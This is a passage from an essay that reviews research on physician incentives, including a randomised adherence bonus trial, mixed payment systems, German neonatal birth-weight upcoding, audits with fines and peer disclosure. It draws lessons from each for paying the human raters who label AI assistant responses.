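Waters and colleagues suggest that luck affects some of Medicare's measures so much that hospitals struggle to respond to them. Raters whose bonus depends on a handful of gold questions face the same problem. Waters and colleagues also note that some hospitals respond to penalties by changing how they document care.

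### A randomised trial of $50 bonuses

*Do physician incentives increase patient medication adherence?* (Kong, Beshears and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of these difficulties because it reports a trial that randomly assigned which practices could earn a bonus. The trial divided 911 small US practices, none of which had volunteered, into four groups. Their 8,935 patients in the trial had not been collecting enough of their medicine for diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. One group of practices could earn $50 for each listed patient who collected enough of one type of medicine to cover at least 80% of days over the next six months. A second group could earn $50 for each of the three types, up to $150 per patient. A third group received only a list of the patients, and a control group received nothing.

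Neither the bonuses nor the lists increased the share of days for which patients had medicine. The results rule out an increase of more than 4.2 percentage points.

The patients' medicine covered an average of about 58% of days in 2011 and about 70% during the six-month trial. Coverage rose just as much in the control group, so without that group the bonuses would have looked like a success. The researchers had selected patients with low coverage in 2011, and some of those patients had just had an unusually bad year. A vendor that offers a bonus to its lowest-scoring raters should expect a similar rebound, since some of those raters were only unlucky.

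One likely reason for the failure is that doctors had little control over what they were supposed to change. Only 60% of the patients saw their doctor during the trial. Kong and colleagues also describe an experiment by Asch and colleagues in which doctors could earn up to $1,024 per patient for lowering cholesterol. Cholesterol fell significantly only when the patients could earn money too.

Raters have an advantage here because they fully control their own labels. A company would lose that advantage if it paid them according to how well the finished assistant performed, since one rater can hardly affect the result. It would do better to pay for specific steps, such as opening a cited source or running a program, which resemble the screening tasks for which payment had such a strong effect in Britain. Software can log these steps, but a rater can open a source without reading it, much as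 a doctor can misreport a blood pressure reading to meet a target.

### Mixing forms of pay

Capitation encourages too little treatment and fee-for-service too much, so a payer can combine them. In the earlier example, where three services was the best number, a physician who gave the patient half weight provided one under capitation and seven with a $60 fee. If the payer combines a fixed sum per patient with a $20 fee per service, the same physician provides three. A physician who gives the patient full weight would provide four, so the ideal mixture depends on how much weight the physician gives the patient, which the payer can't observe.

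Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Introducing Mixed Payment Systems for Physicians*, tested mixed payment with 213 people playing physicians. Mixed payment brought treatment significantly closer to what was best for the patient than either pure system did. Finocchiaro Castro and colleagues describe two later experiments with medical students in which mixing fee-for-service with a fixed payment per case also benefited patients.

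Risk is another reason to guarantee part of a worker's pay. Town, Wholey and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Influence of Incentives on Physicians and Medical Groups*, explain that when income is uncertain and people dislike risk, the best contract combines a guaranteed amount with a weaker link between pay and performance, which economists call a low-powered incentive. This weaker link also reduces the reward for manipulating the measure.

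However, the large programmes do not show that weaker incentives work better. The Premier demonstration offered small payments and had no measurable effect, while the British framework's large payments produced a short-lived gain. The case for weaker incentives therefore rests mainly on theory and laboratory experiments.

For raters, a mixture could mean an hourly wage plus a small payment for each item. The right combination might bring the time they spend closer to what the company wants, because the payment per item discourages lingering while the wage reduces the pressure to rush. But it would not correct a habit of choosing long answers, because neither part of the pay depends on which answer is better. The experiments on physicians also had a known best treatment, so the researchers could tell when the mixture had worked.

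Adding a bonus for quality has had more mixed results. Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that performance pay reduced both overtreatment and undertreatment, but also displaced some of the participants' concern for patients. Finocchiaro Castro and colleagues review an experiment with 143 medical students in which Oxholm and colleagues rewarded participants for getting patients to a health target. When resources were short, the students shifted care from patients who could not reach the target to those who could. A rater with limited time and a bonus for correct answers might likewise give up on difficult items.

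### Birth weights and audits

Hospitals can also increase their income by upcoding, which means recording a costlier diagnosis than the facts support. German hospitals have had a strong incentive to do this with premature babies since 2003, when payment began to depend on birth weight. A hospital earns about €13,500 more for a baby weighing 1,490 grams than for one of 1,510 grams (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015, *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*). Babies normally lose about a tenth of their weight in their first few days, so an auditor who arrives later can hardly ever prove that someone changed the recorded weight.

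Jürges and Köberlein examined about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010. After the new payments began, the records showed too many babies just below the weights where payment jumped and too few just above them. Nothing similar happened at weights that did not affect payment. They estimate that hospitals recorded at least 12,000 babies in too low a weight category and gained nearly €115 million by 2010, or roughly €9,600 per baby.

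Doctors and midwives recorded the weights, but the hospitals received the money. Among babies of similar recorded weight, the staff were more likely to have upcoded those who would probably need long and expensive care. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that people find it easier to cheat when the extra money seems to cover a real cost. Raters who think a time limit is unfair may feel equally justified in guessing, though nobody appears to have tested this.

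Hennig-Schmidt, Jürges and Wiesen (2019), in *Dishonesty in health care practice*, recreated the situation in a laboratory with 98 participants, about half of them medical students. The participants reported babies' birth weights and earned more for some reports than for others. Without audits, about three-quarters of decisions were dishonest. Random audits with fines significantly reduced the dishonesty that an audit could expose, but undetectable upcoding increased.

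*The effects of audits and fines on upcoding in neonatology* (Groß, Jürges and Wiesen, 2021) reports a second experiment, which varied the audits. Infrequent audits reduced dishonest reporting only when they came with fines. With fines in place, more frequent audits helped only if participants could not switch to less profitable but undetectable lies.

These results give some support to the concern that gold questions would lead raters to take more care over clear items and less over close calls, where carelessness is hard to detect. The comparison is inexact because the participants knew the true birth weight and lied about it, whereas a careless rater may never find out which response is better.

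Fines would also be hard to set. Suppose skipping a careful reading saves a rater four minutes worth $1, and an expert checks one item in 20. On clear items, a rater who flips a coin instead is wrong half the time and gets caught on one item in 40, so a fine of just over $40 makes carelessness unprofitable. On items where careful raters agree with the expert only 65% of the time, flipping a coin raises the chance of disagreement from 35% to 50%, so the fine has to exceed $133. A careful rater would then lose an average of $2.33 per item in fines, more than twice what the four minutes are worth.

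The German study found a clear pattern across thousands of birth weights, although no single weight proved that anyone had cheated. This suggests a gentler use of audits. A vendor that paid a bonus to raters who agreed with their colleagues at least 80% of the time, and showed them their running scores, could check whether unusually many finished just above 80%. An excess there would show that the bonus was affecting how people worked, but not which labels were wrong.

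### Colleagues and professional norms

Doctors may also behave better when colleagues can see what they do. In *Does performance disclosure influence physicians' medical decisions?*, Godager, Hennig-Schmidt and Iversen (2016) tested this with 51 medical students paid a fee for each service. When the researchers disclosed the students' decisions to their peers, the students became more likely to follow the medical norm or to choose the treatment with the greatest combined benefit for patient and physician. Finocchiaro Castro and colleagues also cite Brock and colleagues, who found that practising clinicians performed better when peers monitored and encouraged them.

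When no one knows which response is better, raters who see one another's labels may simply copy the majority. The medical students' peers, by contrast, could tell a good decision from a bad one because the experiment specified how much each treatment helped the patient. A vendor could avoid this copying by sharing scores on gold questions, or by letting raters read a colleague's explanation only after making their own choice.

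Disclosure may depend on a sense of professional duty that doctors already have. Town and colleagues describe medical training as one of the most intense forms of socialisation in any profession, and expect incentives to work better when they fit the profession's values. The review by Finocchiaro Castro and colleagues also covers an experiment by Kesternich and colleagues with 266 medical students. Reminders of the Hippocratic Oath made participants more generous to the people their decisions affected, especially when the instructions described a medical situation.

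Raters have no common oath, and the norms that experts bring from other professions cover only part of the work. Legal training, for example, offers little guidance on whether a chatbot should sound warm or reserved. A vendor could ask a random half of its raters to sign a short pledge to read both responses, which would cost almost nothing. It could then compare the two halves on gold questions to see whether the pledge made raters more careful on clear items.
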